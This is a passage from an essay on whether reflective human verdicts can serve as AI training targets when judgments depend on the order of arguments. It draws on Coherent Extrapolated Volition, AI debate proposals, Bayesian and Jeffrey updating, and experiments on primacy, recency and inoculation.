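The natural reply is that the details may not matter, because most reasonable processes might reach the same verdict. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible. Some people go further and say it is rational to bet on it, because a person gains by deferring to the processes if they agree and loses nothing if they don't. A reader of the essay objected that this is true only of someone whose values are still unformed. A person with firm convictions could give up something she thinks worth fighting for because of a process that might easily have gone another way.

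Carlsmith also suggests living with some indeterminacy. His possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but few of them would probably devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would still be a mistake. Similarly, every careful version of the resident might agree that children's asthma matters and that the cleaner needs a way to get home, but still disagree about the charge.

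## The view that only verdicts that survive reordering should count

A middle view starts from the judgments that every careful version of the resident would share. It holds that a reflective verdict is a suitable training target only if many reasonable routes of reflection lead to it. If they lead to different verdicts, the question is undetermined, and training shouldn't reward any of them as correct.

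A developer could follow this rule without knowing whether each person has a single reflective verdict. If the resident has one, careful routes should mostly agree, so the rule excludes few verdicts. If she doesn't, the rule stops the developer from accidentally choosing a verdict for her through the speaking order. The rule does the most harm if she has a single verdict but the available routes are too poor to reach it reliably, because it would then treat questions that have an answer as undetermined.

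A verdict that survives reordering may still be wrong, because reordering detects only the mistakes that order causes. Kelly and McGrath imagine a man who is sure that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He might keep that belief whatever order he heard the arguments in.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), concerns humankind as a whole. Yudkowsky proposed that people give an extremely powerful AI the goal of doing whatever humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they converge.

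His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would ask for box B if he knew. It is much harder to predict what Fred would want after years of education, and Yudkowsky describes three problems. *Spread* means that several outcomes are likely and nobody can predict which will happen. *Muddle* means that a person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to his present self. The resident's two possible years are a case of spread. Neither version of her is muddled, since each has a clear and stable view.

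Yudkowsky wants the AI to become reluctant to act on a "yes" much faster than it stops heeding a "no" as spread, muddle and distance grow. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, still requires agreement. The AI acts to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

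If people's wishes fail to cohere, Yudkowsky would let the AI change the order in which it works through its questions about what people want and try once more. If that failed too, the AI should conclude that humankind doesn't want anything coherent on the matter. He allows only two orders because an AI that could search through every order might find agreement that isn't really there.

This is less strict than the middle view. If the first order produced coherent support for the driving charge, the AI would stop there and never discover that the second order would have produced coherent opposition. On the middle view, it would have to try both orders and act only if the results matched.

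### Inaction and further deliberation

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose a similar fallback for ordinary disagreement. They count a system as aligned if it recognizes what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work however the uncertainty is resolved. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, the system can choose an action that is reasonable either way, or leave people to deliberate further. They accept that this isn't always possible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right. But they believe that decisions affecting long-term safety usually leave time to wait and gather more data.

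Waiting helps if the resident lacks a fact. It may not help if her verdict depends on the order in which she heard the arguments, because both versions of her already know those arguments and another year might not change either verdict. An action that both versions can accept is more promising. For example, both might support the charge if the council spent some of the revenue on a night bus or exempted people who work at night. People could miss this option if they debate only whether to be for or against the charge.

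### Which differences of order are irrelevant

Reordering is a fair test only if it leaves the content unchanged. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, asks what readers imagine when told that Alice is pregnant and then that Bob visits her. Most people will imagine a different story if the sentence about the visit comes first, because they treat the order of the sentences as the order of events.

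Order also matters when one statement depends on another. A doctor who talks about fine particles must first explain what they are. A rebuttal must come after the claim it answers, since a listener can't judge the rebuttal without having heard the claim.

Suppose a meeting consists of an explanation of how the charge works, the doctor's case, a reply to the doctor, the shopkeeper's case, and a reply to the shopkeeper. These five statements can come in 120 orders. If the explanation must come first and each reply must follow its target, only six remain, three with the doctor's case before the shopkeeper's and three with it after. The resident's verdict survives reordering if she would reach it in all six. With ten arguments and ten replies, more than two quadrillion orders would remain, so anyone running the test would have to sample them.

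It is harder to know what to do when an early argument changes how much weight someone gives a later one. If the doctor speaks first, the resident may come to see driving as a harm to other people, and then hear the cleaner's complaint as a request for an exception. One could say that the doctor gave the resident a concept she needed, or that he gained an advantage just by speaking first.

One check is to ask her to restate the cleaner's argument in terms the cleaner would accept. If she can't, the order has interfered with her understanding, and a clearer presentation might fix it. If she can restate both arguments in either order and her verdict still depends on the order, there is no misunderstanding to fix. People who believe in path dependence would then accept both verdicts as legitimate. Supporters of the middle view don't have to decide whether one verdict is a mistake, because either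 way the speaking order is a bad reason to reward one side.

### Order in probability theory

Bayesian updating specifies more exactly when order should make no difference. The two independent asthma studies gave the same odds in either order, but studies don't have to be independent for this to happen. Suppose two studies used the same hospital records, and either one, read alone, would triple the resident's odds that the charge will reduce asthma. The second one she reads adds little new information, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If she starts at even odds, she ends at 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 to 1 whichever she reads first. An argument can therefore properly count for less because of what came before it, as long as the combined effect is the same in either order.

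This calculation assumes she is certain what each study reported. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that leave a person less than certain, known as *Jeffrey conditionalization*. If an experience changes her probability for a claim *E* to *q*, her new probability for another claim *H* is

*P*new(*H*) = *q* × *P*(*H* | *E*) + (1 − *q*) × *P*(*H* | not *E*)

where *P*(*H* | *E*) is the probability she gives *H* if *E* is true.

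Let *E* be the claim that most night workers have another way home, and *H* the claim that cleaning firms will lose staff because of the charge. The resident gives *H* a probability of 10% if *E* is true and 60% if it is false. She starts 50% sure of *E*. A transport officer's talk leaves her 80% sure, and the cleaner's talk then leaves her 30% sure. Her probability for *H* ends at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%. If we enter the two figures in the opposite order, she ends up 80% sure of *E*, and her probability for *H* is 20%.

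The second figure replaces the first. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) calls this overwriting, and contrasts it with methods that record how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. Those methods give the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. If two pieces of evidence are incompatible, these methods assign the combination a probability of zero, which may mean the model is wrong.

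Jacobs shows how much the choice of updating rule can matter. In his example, a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule treats 80% as the corrected probability of a positive result, which makes the chance of disease 12%. A rival rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl treats the uncertain reading as evidence to combine with the low initial chance of a positive result, which makes the chance of disease 3%. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief and Pearl's to refine one.

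Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defended Jeffrey's rule on the grounds that reversing the figures doesn't reverse the experiences behind them. To illustrate, we can measure each talk by how much it multiplies the resident's odds. The officer multiplied them by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the cleaner then multiplied them by 3/28, from 4:1 to 3:7. If the cleaner had spoken first with the same force, the odds would have fallen to 3:28, or about 10%, and the officer would then have raised them to 3:7, the same 30% as in the original order. The figures for the reversed meeting are therefore 10% and then 30%, so entering 30% and then 80% describes a different pair of experiences.

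Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that this fails as a general defence. If Lange is right, Jeffrey's rule takes a different kind of input from ordinary Bayesian updating, and Cassell argues that this difference is a defect. Daniel Garber raised a problem for fixed multipliers too, in 1980. If the officer's talk always multiplied her odds by 4, hearing it three times would multiply them by 64, although she would learn nothing new after the first time.

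A debate judge therefore shows a warning sign of irrationality if she would reach a different final probability after hearing the same speeches in another order, provided they conveyed the same information. Changing her probability after each speech is not a sign of irrationality. This test works only for factual claims, so it can't show that a judge who weighs fairness against health differently in different orders has made a mistake.

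### Objections to the middle view

The rule may leave too few questions settled. Suppose the resident has an independent 95% chance of reaching the same verdict on each of 20 routes. All 20 will agree only 36% of the time. Requiring at least 18 to agree raises this to 92%, but someone has to choose the threshold. While writing his essay, Yudkowsky came to worry about a similar problem. If replacing a flawed starting design requires very wide agreement, the flaws may last, so he decided that a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite it. He also moved his cautious rules about "yes" and "no" from the core of the design to optional additions.

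Counting only verdicts that survive reordering is most useful if there are many hard questions on which people disagree at first but reach the same verdict after careful reflection, whatever the order of the arguments. It is less useful if only verdicts on easy questions survive, because people hardly need a debate to answer those.

A second objection is that inaction is also a choice. If the charge would prevent 40 hospital admissions a year, a council that waits for agreement accepts 40 more admissions each year. If the charge were already in place, the same disagreement would keep it in force. The resident's reasons are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which policy came first. Giving more weight to "no" doesn't avoid this, because a council can describe the same vote as refusing a new charge or refusing to let pollution continue.

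Irving and Askell note that inaction matches what would happen if no powerful AI existed. This is a reasonable defence when an AI is about to act irreversibly, but a council asking for advice has to keep or change its policy whatever the AI does. Supporters of the middle view can separate the AI's verdict from the council's decision. The AI could report that careful people's views on the charge depend on the order of the arguments, and the council could still vote. In training, the judge could declare a tie, which Irving and Askell allow. The council would then need another way to decide, but nobody would mistake its decision for the resident's reflective verdict.

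Someone must also choose which routes count. An official who wanted the charge could exclude every route that begins with the cleaner, and support for the charge would then look robust. Yudkowsky admits that programmers have this kind of power. Different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and he would accept any that makes a good world to live in. That may be good enough for someone trying to avoid catastrophe, but the council still wouldn't know which route to trust.

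The official would find it harder to cheat if she had to fix the rules before seeing any verdicts, and if every route that opened with one side were matched by one that opened with the other. But these precautions only control who speaks first. Whoever designs the process still decides who is invited to speak, how long the resident may think, and what counts as a reasonable route, so the middle view reduces the designer's influence without removing it.

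### Where the views part

The three views give people reasons to expect different experimental results, or to draw different conclusions from them. The disagreement turns largely on these questions:

- When people hear two opposing arguments in turn, which side gains, and by how much? If the gap is tiny, the three views recommend nearly the same training.
- Can the first speaker weaken the second speaker's case in advance? If so, giving the other side the last word may not make the debate fair.
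- How far do wording and starting numbers move moral and policy judgments? A verdict could survive every reordering and still depend on the wording that all the routes shared.
- Do these effects approach zero as people gain expertise, information and time, or do they level off?
- Do people's stated reasons support their judgments? People who keep a judgment after giving up every reason for it may not be following the arguments to a verdict at all.
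- Which procedures reduce order and framing effects, and do they bring opposing groups to the same answer? A procedure that only makes each person more consistent could leave two stable verdicts in place.
- Do people and AI models show these effects when they judge AI debates?

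## Which side gains when two opposing arguments are heard in turn

The earliest well-known answer came from the psychologist Frederick Lund, who reported in 1925 that when an instructor argued both sides of an issue to college students, the side they heard first was more persuasive. He called this the "law of primacy in persuasion". An order effect is called a *primacy effect* when what comes first has more influence, and a *recency effect* when what comes last does. If Lund was right, the doctor and the shopkeeper should both want to speak first at the public meeting.

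### Why the law of primacy failed

Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale tested the law and published their results in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). Cohen (1964) describes the main experiments in *The Communication*. Hovland and Mandell gave half of their participants the arguments for a proposal first and the other half the arguments against. Everyone filled in an anonymous questionnaire after each side. Some groups favoured the side they had heard first, but most favoured the one they had heard last.

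Hovland and Mandell suspected that Lund's classroom setting explained the difference. His students may have worked harder to learn the first lesson, and stating an opinion after it may have committed them to that opinion. Another experiment in the volume tested the second idea. Participants heard one side of an issue without knowing that the other was coming. Half then wrote down their opinions for publication, and half wrote them anonymously. The other side then had less effect on those who had written for publication. The researchers thought these people wanted to look consistent, a motive unrelated to which side had better arguments.

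Abraham Luchins had participants read two blocks of text about a stranger, one that made him seem introverted and one that made him seem extroverted. The first block had more influence on their impressions of him. When Luchins warned some participants that first impressions can mislead, the second block had more influence instead, especially if the warning came before they had read anything. Doing arithmetic between the blocks had a similar but weaker effect. The warned participants seem to have corrected too much, which casts some doubt on the idea that people who know about order effects can correct for them.

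### Delays between speeches and before the judgment

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell thought timing might explain the mixed results. In 1959 they edited court transcripts from a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer, putting the plaintiff's material in one block and the defendant's in another, and varied which block came first. The second block followed the first either immediately or a week later, and participants gave their judgment either right after the second block or a week after it. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* also describes the experiment.

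Miller and Campbell attributed the results to forgetting. They assumed that the first block has a lasting advantage, and that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a block has a strength of 100 when it is fresh, 85 once the other block has followed it, 40 after a week and 30 after two weeks, and that the first block always gets a bonus of 15.

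| Between the blocks | Before the judgment | First block (invented) | Second block (invented) | Side that gained in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | No delay | 85 + 15 = 100 | 100 | Neither |
| No delay | One week | 40 + 15 = 55 | 40 | First |
| One week | No delay | 40 + 15 = 55 | 100 | Second |
| One week | One week | 30 + 15 = 45 | 40 | Neither |

The explanation fits all four results if we treat the small difference in the last row as too slight to detect. But if forgetting drives opinion, people who remember more of one side should lean further toward it. According to Steven Smith's encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, memory did not strongly predict persuasion. Timing clearly mattered in this experiment, but forgetting may not be the reason.

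The second row is the most important one for the resident because simply waiting before she makes up her mind may not remove a leaning she has at the end of the meeting. Miller and Campbell's participants had no such leaning at the end of the session, but one appeared during the following week. A defender of the single-verdict view can reply that they had spent the week forgetting the case rather than reflecting on it. The resident could take notes and reread them to avoid forgetting.

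### Thinking harder about the arguments

Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, proposed that whether the first or second argument gains depends on how much people think about what they hear. In two experiments they varied the order of two opposing messages and how relevant the topic was to the participants. The first message had more influence on participants' final judgment when the situation encouraged them to think hard about the messages, and the second had more when it didn't.

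A likely explanation is that someone who thinks hard about the doctor's case comes up with her own reasons for agreeing with it, so she already has a position to defend when she hears the shopkeeper. Someone who is only half listening has no such position and remembers the shopkeeper's speech best.

More thought reversed the direction of the order effects instead of shrinking them toward zero, which is a problem for the idea that reflection removes them. The two tendencies may cancel out at some intermediate level of effort. A researcher would find no order effect if they tested only people at that level, or if they averaged careful and careless participants together.

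Qiu and Wang (2011), in *The Effects Of Message Order And Information Chunking On eWOM*, found the same pattern with online product reviews grouped into positive and negative. People who enjoy thinking showed primacy, while people who don't showed recency. The grouping seems to matter, because when arguments for and against a policy are mixed together without labels, less motivated readers can show more primacy than motivated ones. A public meeting with one long speech from each side is a grouped format. An AI debate falls between the grouped and mixed formats, because the sides alternate but the judge knows which side made each statement.

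Defenders of the single-verdict view can still reply that participants who thought hard about the first message did so before they had heard the second. Ideal reflection would include going back to the first message afterwards and questioning it just as hard, and Haugtvedt and Wegener's result doesn't show that order would still matter after that. The result does suggest that telling a judge to concentrate is not enough to remove the effect of order, although Smith's entry mentions work by Philip Tetlock and others in which people who felt responsible for a decision showed smaller order effects.

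The result also makes training harder to correct, because speaking last can help or hurt a debater, depending on the judge's effort and the length of a delay. A developer could much more easily subtract a fixed advantage, such as five percentage points added to the chance of winning.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model that predicts when each effect will occur. In their *belief-adjustment model*, a person starts with a belief and adjusts it each time she gets a new piece of evidence. Let *S* be her current belief, between 0 and 1, and let *s* be the strength of the next argument, also between 0 and 1. Then

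after an argument for: *S*new = *S* + *β*(1 − *S*)*s*

after an argument against: *S*new = *S* − *αSs*

where *β* and *α* are her sensitivity to arguments for and against. An argument for the claim closes part of the gap between her belief and certainty, so it has more effect when her belief is low. An argument against removes part of the belief she has, so it has more effect when her belief is high. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

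Suppose the resident starts with a belief of 0.5 that the charge will reduce asthma. The doctor argues that it will, and the shopkeeper argues that it won't. Both arguments have a strength of 0.6, and she is fully sensitive to each, so *α* = *β* = 1. We can compare her with a Bayesian who multiplies the odds by 4 after hearing the doctor and by 1/4 after hearing the shopkeeper.

| | Doctor, then shopkeeper | Shopkeeper, then doctor |
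|---|---|---|
| Resident after the first speech | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Resident after the second speech | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |
| Bayesian after the first speech | odds 4:1, or 0.8 | odds 1:4, or 0.2 |
| Bayesian after the second speech | odds 1:1, or 0.5 | odds 1:1, or 0.5 |

The resident and the Bayesian agree after the first speech. After the second, the Bayesian returns to 0.5, but the resident goes past it and ends up leaning toward whoever spoke last.

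If the arguments have strengths *a* and *b*, her final beliefs under the two orders differ by *αβab*, which here is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Her starting belief cancels out, so the gap is the same whether she came to the meeting undecided or nearly convinced. The gap grows quickly with the strength of the arguments, and is only 0.04 when both have strength 0.2. The model therefore implies that speaking last becomes more valuable if training makes both debaters more persuasive. Two arguments on the same side, however, have the same combined effect in either order.

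*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested some of these predictions. Participants showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the formula implies. The effect persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

The model also gives reason to doubt that the repetition in Brandt's procedure remedies order effects. If the resident hears the two speeches over and over and each keeps its full force, her belief ends up alternating between about 0.29 after each speech by the shopkeeper and about 0.71 after each speech by the doctor. It may be more realistic to assume that the speeches lose force as they become familiar. If their strength halves in each round, the swings shrink until her belief settles near 0.42 if the doctor opened the first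 round and near 0.58 if the shopkeeper did. This is path dependence, since further repetition would not move her from either end point.

People may not follow the formula for that long. Someone who has heard the same two speeches five times might stop adjusting her belief and start comparing the speeches. Hogarth and Einhorn recognised that people can judge evidence in more than one way, and the difference matters.

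### Judging step by step or at the end

In *step-by-step judgment*, a person gives an opinion after each item of evidence, and in *end-of-sequence judgment*, she gives one opinion after hearing it all. Hogarth and Einhorn expected short, simple tasks to produce recency in step-by-step judgment and primacy in end-of-sequence judgment. For complex tasks they expected recency either way, because people who can't keep everything in mind would update as they went along, even if nobody asked for their opinion until the end.

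Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie explained jurors' verdicts differently. In their *story model*, jurors fit the evidence into a story of what happened and judge how coherent it is. If people do this when they judge after hearing all the evidence, it should matter little which side's evidence came first.

In England and Wales the defence may speak last, while in US federal trials the prosecution gets a final rebuttal. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the order matters, using a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Their 159 participants read four pieces of evidence from one side, then four from the other. One group rated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other only after each set of four.

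People who judged piece by piece gave an average final rating of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Qiao and Lagnado found no significant order effect in the other group, even though they had also given a rating halfway through.

In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a set. The final ratings were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that the recency effect depends on people judging the most recent evidence piece by piece. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. From the reported statistics, the true difference could plausibly range from about 4 points in favour of the first side to about 15 in favour of the last.

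Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not, then calculated what a Bayesian would conclude from each person's answers. The people who judged piece by piece came close to these figures at every step, which is surprising because they also showed a recency effect. Order may have changed how strong the evidence seemed to them. Someone who has just read the defence's case may find the prosecution's evidence more striking than someone who reads it first, and then update correctly on that impression. Alternatively, they may have made small errors that added up over eight steps, which the comparison could miss because each calculation started from the participant's previous rating. The first explanation would be more troubling for the single-verdict view, which needs arguments to have fixed weights.

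The people who judged at the end were less affected by order, but they did not follow Bayes' rule more closely. When the defence came last, their average rating was 0.50, while Bayes' rule applied to their own answers gave 0.63. They may have left out evidence that didn't fit their story, or found it hard to estimate the likelihood of four pieces of evidence at once. So judging at the end can make a verdict more consistent across orders without making it more accurate.

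*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports a related result from 1,124 people in Germany who already believed in homeopathy. Most of them read about individual studies that seemed to support it and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, they also rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was after each text. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to give up their belief if they read about the consensus last.

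The third experiment repeated this and found a difference of 18 points. But when the researchers left out the rating between the two texts, the order made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that someone who has just read supportive studies rates the research as trustworthy, and then finds it harder to dismiss the same research when it contradicts her view. A public statement had protected the first side in the Yale experiment, but here a private rating helped the last side, because participants had committed themselves to trusting the research rather than to a conclusion about homeopathy.

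These results complicate Irving and colleagues' suggestion to ask a debate judge for an opinion at several points to see whether it has settled, because the questions themselves might produce an order effect. A safer check would be to question some judges along the way and others only at the end, then compare their final verdicts.

### The same belief reached by different routes

Average effects don't show whether everyone is slightly sensitive to order or a few people are very sensitive to it. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, separated these possibilities by giving each participant the same evidence in several orders. A computer picked one of two decks of cards. Deck A was mostly blue and Deck B was mostly orange (60% in one version). Participants saw four cards from the chosen deck, one at a time, with each card returned before the next was drawn. After each card,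 they estimated the probability that the computer had picked Deck A.

Three blue cards and one orange card imply a 69% chance of Deck A, regardless of the order in which they are drawn. About 70% of participants gave similar estimates in every order. The other 30% overreacted when the orange card came last, giving estimates that were on average 38 percentage points lower than when it came second or third. Many of them put the chance of Deck A below 50%, although most of the cards favoured it. In a version with 80% of one colour in each deck, 23% of participants behaved this way. Sarnoff excluded people who made basic mistakes in at least half of their decisions, so the share may be higher in the general population.

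The overreaction was also brief. After two blue cards and then an orange one, the average estimate was 9 points lower than after the same cards in other orders. One more blue card almost closed the gap. This lends some support to the single-verdict view, since it suggests people recover if they keep getting evidence. But a debate judge may have to decide straight after the last speech.

Sarnoff also tested a second property, *prior sufficiency*. A Bayesian's current belief sums up everything she has learned, so her next belief should depend only on the current one and the new evidence. Sarnoff compares a manager's judgments of two workers. The manager has watched one of them for a year and is 70% confident that he is good. She has just hired the other, and a report from his previous employer also makes her 70% confident in him. If both do well on the same task, her confidence in each should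 rise by the same amount.

To test this, Sarnoff gave the participants a second set of problems. Suppose someone had put the chance of Deck A at 75% after three cards and then saw an orange one. In the matching problem, Sarnoff told her at the start that the chance of Deck A was 75% and asked what she would think if she drew a single orange card. Under prior sufficiency, her two answers should be the same.

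The estimates differed systematically, even among people who were not sensitive to order. They were usually more extreme when people had built up the belief card by card. With the 60% decks, the average gap after the fourth card ranged from 4 to 13 points, depending on the sequence. Sarnoff describes these violations as uniform across the population. A few individuals may have satisfied the rule, but both the order-sensitive group and the rest violated it on average.

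One reason seems to be that people looked at the whole set of cards instead of just updating their last estimate. Three blue cards and one orange card support Deck A as strongly as two blue cards, because one blue and the orange cancel out. But the participants who weren't sensitive to order gave estimates 7 points higher after the four cards than after the two, as though more cards meant stronger evidence. Their screen showed every card they had drawn, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

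Order independence and prior sufficiency rule out different kinds of path dependence. If the resident is order independent, she reaches the same verdict whether the doctor or the shopkeeper speaks first. But if she violates prior sufficiency, her verdict may still depend on whether she formed her opinion over ten speeches or from a summary that left her equally confident. Reversing the speakers would not reveal this, because she hears ten speeches in either order. Someone who counts only verdicts that stay the same after reordering might therefore accept one that depends on how the debate divided up the evidence.

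Violating prior sufficiency isn't always a fault when people reflect on values. Someone who retains only her current belief can't reconsider the thinking that led to it. In the example of the stove and van fees, the resident could appreciate a better principle only if she gave some weight to an intuition she had already abandoned. A person who reviews all the evidence each time can at least do that. Sarnoff's participants counted their cards badly, but keeping the earlier cards in view would also let someone undo an early mistake.

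### From cards and trials to moral questions

The cards make it easy to identify mistakes because everyone agrees on how strongly each card supports each deck. An orange card means the same thing whether it comes first or last. But a moral argument can change how people understand later ones, as the doctor's speech might change how they understand the cleaner's complaint. The order of the cards can't have this effect, so Sarnoff's finding that most people are order independent doesn't show that most would be when judging the driving charge.

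Mock trials are closer, because jurors have to interpret evidence and decide whom to believe, and one piece of evidence can change the meaning of another. But whether the defendant killed her children doesn't depend on what the jurors think. Qiao and Lagnado's participants also spent only about nine minutes on a case that affected nobody they knew. Someone who has argued for years about driving in the city may be harder to move with two speeches, although in the belief-adjustment model a firm starting opinion would not protect her.

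The persuasion experiments include questions of policy, so they are the closest to the driving charge, but they have the same limit as the others. Miller and Campbell followed people for two weeks at most, and none of these researchers asked participants to go back over both sides until their opinions stopped changing. Their results show that order can affect the opinions of people who have heard both sides once, and that delay, effort and the way a researcher asks for an opinion can change which side benefits.

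Comparing the resident with a Bayesian can reveal a mistake only on a factual question, such as whether the charge will reduce asthma. If asked whether cleaner air justifies the cost to night workers, the resident might end at 0.32 in one order and 0.68 in the other. That difference could come from an error in weighing the arguments or from two defensible ways of weighing them.

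## Whether the first speaker can disarm the second

If the doctor speaks first at the public meeting, he can use part of his time to warn the resident that the shopkeeper will say the charge will ruin local shops, and to explain why he thinks this is wrong. Psychologists call this *inoculation*, by analogy with a vaccine. It means making people resistant to an argument by showing them a weak form of it beforehand and refuting it.

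The shopkeeper, speaking second, can answer what the doctor actually said. So inoculation gives the first speaker an advantage only if refuting an argument in advance works better than answering it afterwards.

### McGuire's experiments

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. They wanted beliefs that people had never had to defend, so they chose *cultural truisms*, which almost everyone around the participants accepted without question. Some participants read arguments for the truism (the supportive treatment). Others read arguments against it, along with refutations of those arguments (the refutational treatment). A third group read neither. A few days later, participants read a strong attack on the truism, and those who had read the refutations changed their minds least.

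Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, using truisms about antibiotics and spending on education. The attack came two to seven days after the treatment. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points in the inoculated group, 2.40 in the supportive group and 2.22 in the untreated group.

Part of that gap arose because the inoculated group already believed the truisms slightly less before the attack, so their belief had less room to fall. This was probably because they had just read objections to the truisms. After the attack, the inoculated group averaged 11.51 and the other two groups averaged 10.97 and 10.91. This difference of about half a point is more relevant to a debate, where only the judge's final position counts.

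*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) also tested defences that came after the attack. The 168 students who took part read all the messages in a single session. The truisms were that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, see a doctor once a year and brush their teeth after every meal, and that penicillin had been of great benefit. Without any messages, the students' average belief in the truisms was 12.44 out of 15.

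| What students read besides the attack | Belief if they read it before the attack | Belief if they read it after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Refutations of the arguments in the attack | 12.16 | 12.31 |
| Refutations of other arguments | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Supporting arguments, plus refutations of the arguments in the attack | 11.51 | 12.19 |
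| Supporting arguments, plus refutations of other arguments | 11.25 | 11.66 |

Refuting the attack's arguments kept belief close to its normal level, and refuting them before the attack worked about as well as refuting them afterwards. McGuire had expected defences to work better after the attack. The results for the combined defences were in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

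McGuire also measured belief in students who read a defence and no attack. Supporting arguments raised it to 13.48, while refutations alone left it at 11.30. Supporting arguments therefore made the belief look strongest, even though they protected it least against attack. Asking a judge for her opinion at intervals during a debate may miss this kind of effect. The doctor's warning might not change the resident's opinion but still change how she responds to the shopkeeper.

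### Threat and prepared replies

Inoculation may work by creating *threat*, the realization that a belief is open to attack, which motivates a person to look for reasons to hold it. It may also work by giving her a counterargument to use when she hears the objection.

McGuire's results support the second mechanism most directly, since refutations alone helped only when the attack used the arguments they had refuted. The results also give some indirect support for threat. Supporting arguments did little by themselves, perhaps because students saw no need to defend a belief so obvious. When a refutation had shown them that people attack the belief, the same supporting arguments helped them resist objections they had never seen.

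In two earlier experiments, refutations alone had protected people against new objections, but the attack came two days or a week later. McGuire suggested that people need this time to think of their own reasons. If he was right, a warning given minutes before the shopkeeper speaks should protect the resident only against the arguments it covers.

Banas and Rains published a meta-analysis of inoculation research in 2010, and their results fit neither mechanism neatly. They found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened. They also found that inoculation protected people about equally well against arguments the treatment had mentioned and arguments it had not. Prepared replies can't be the whole explanation, because the treatment gave people no replies to the arguments it hadn't mentioned.

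Threat may matter even less in a debate. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, point out that persuasion researchers usually don't warn participants that a persuasive message is coming, because they assume a warning would make participants resist it. A debate judge always knows that another speaker is coming, so she learns little from the doctor's warning.

### The size of the effect and how long it lasts

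Banas and Rains found that inoculated people resisted an attack better than untreated people by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of inoculated people are more resistant than the average untreated person, compared with half if the treatment did nothing. The advantage over supportive treatments was only about 0.2 standard deviations. The studies Banas and Rains pooled include none of McGuire's own experiments because, as Fransen and colleagues explain, he reported too few statistics.

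Protection was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately, but it declined after two weeks. In more recent work on misinformation, inoculation by text had also weakened after about 30 days but still showed signs of working, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

A debate ends long before the resistance fades, so decay doesn't limit what a debater can gain. Decay matters more for the dispute about reflective verdicts. If the resident reflects for a year, resistance that fades within weeks shouldn't change what she concludes, unless she has spent those weeks forming other beliefs based on the doctor's case.

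### Refuting first or answering later

In research on misinformation, *prebunking* means refuting a false claim before people meet it, or warning them about the tricks behind it, and *debunking* means correcting it afterwards. In *Timing Matters*, Lorko, Čavojová and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in four experiments with 3,066 participants, using claims about the war in Ukraine, politics, climate and health.

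Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues, who worked on the same project, describe two of these experiments in a commentary for Slovakia's Institute for Financial Policy. One group rated the false claims and then read facts that refuted them. Another read the facts and rated the claims immediately afterwards. A third read the facts but did not see the claims until two weeks later. The researchers compared all three groups' ratings at two weeks with a control group's.

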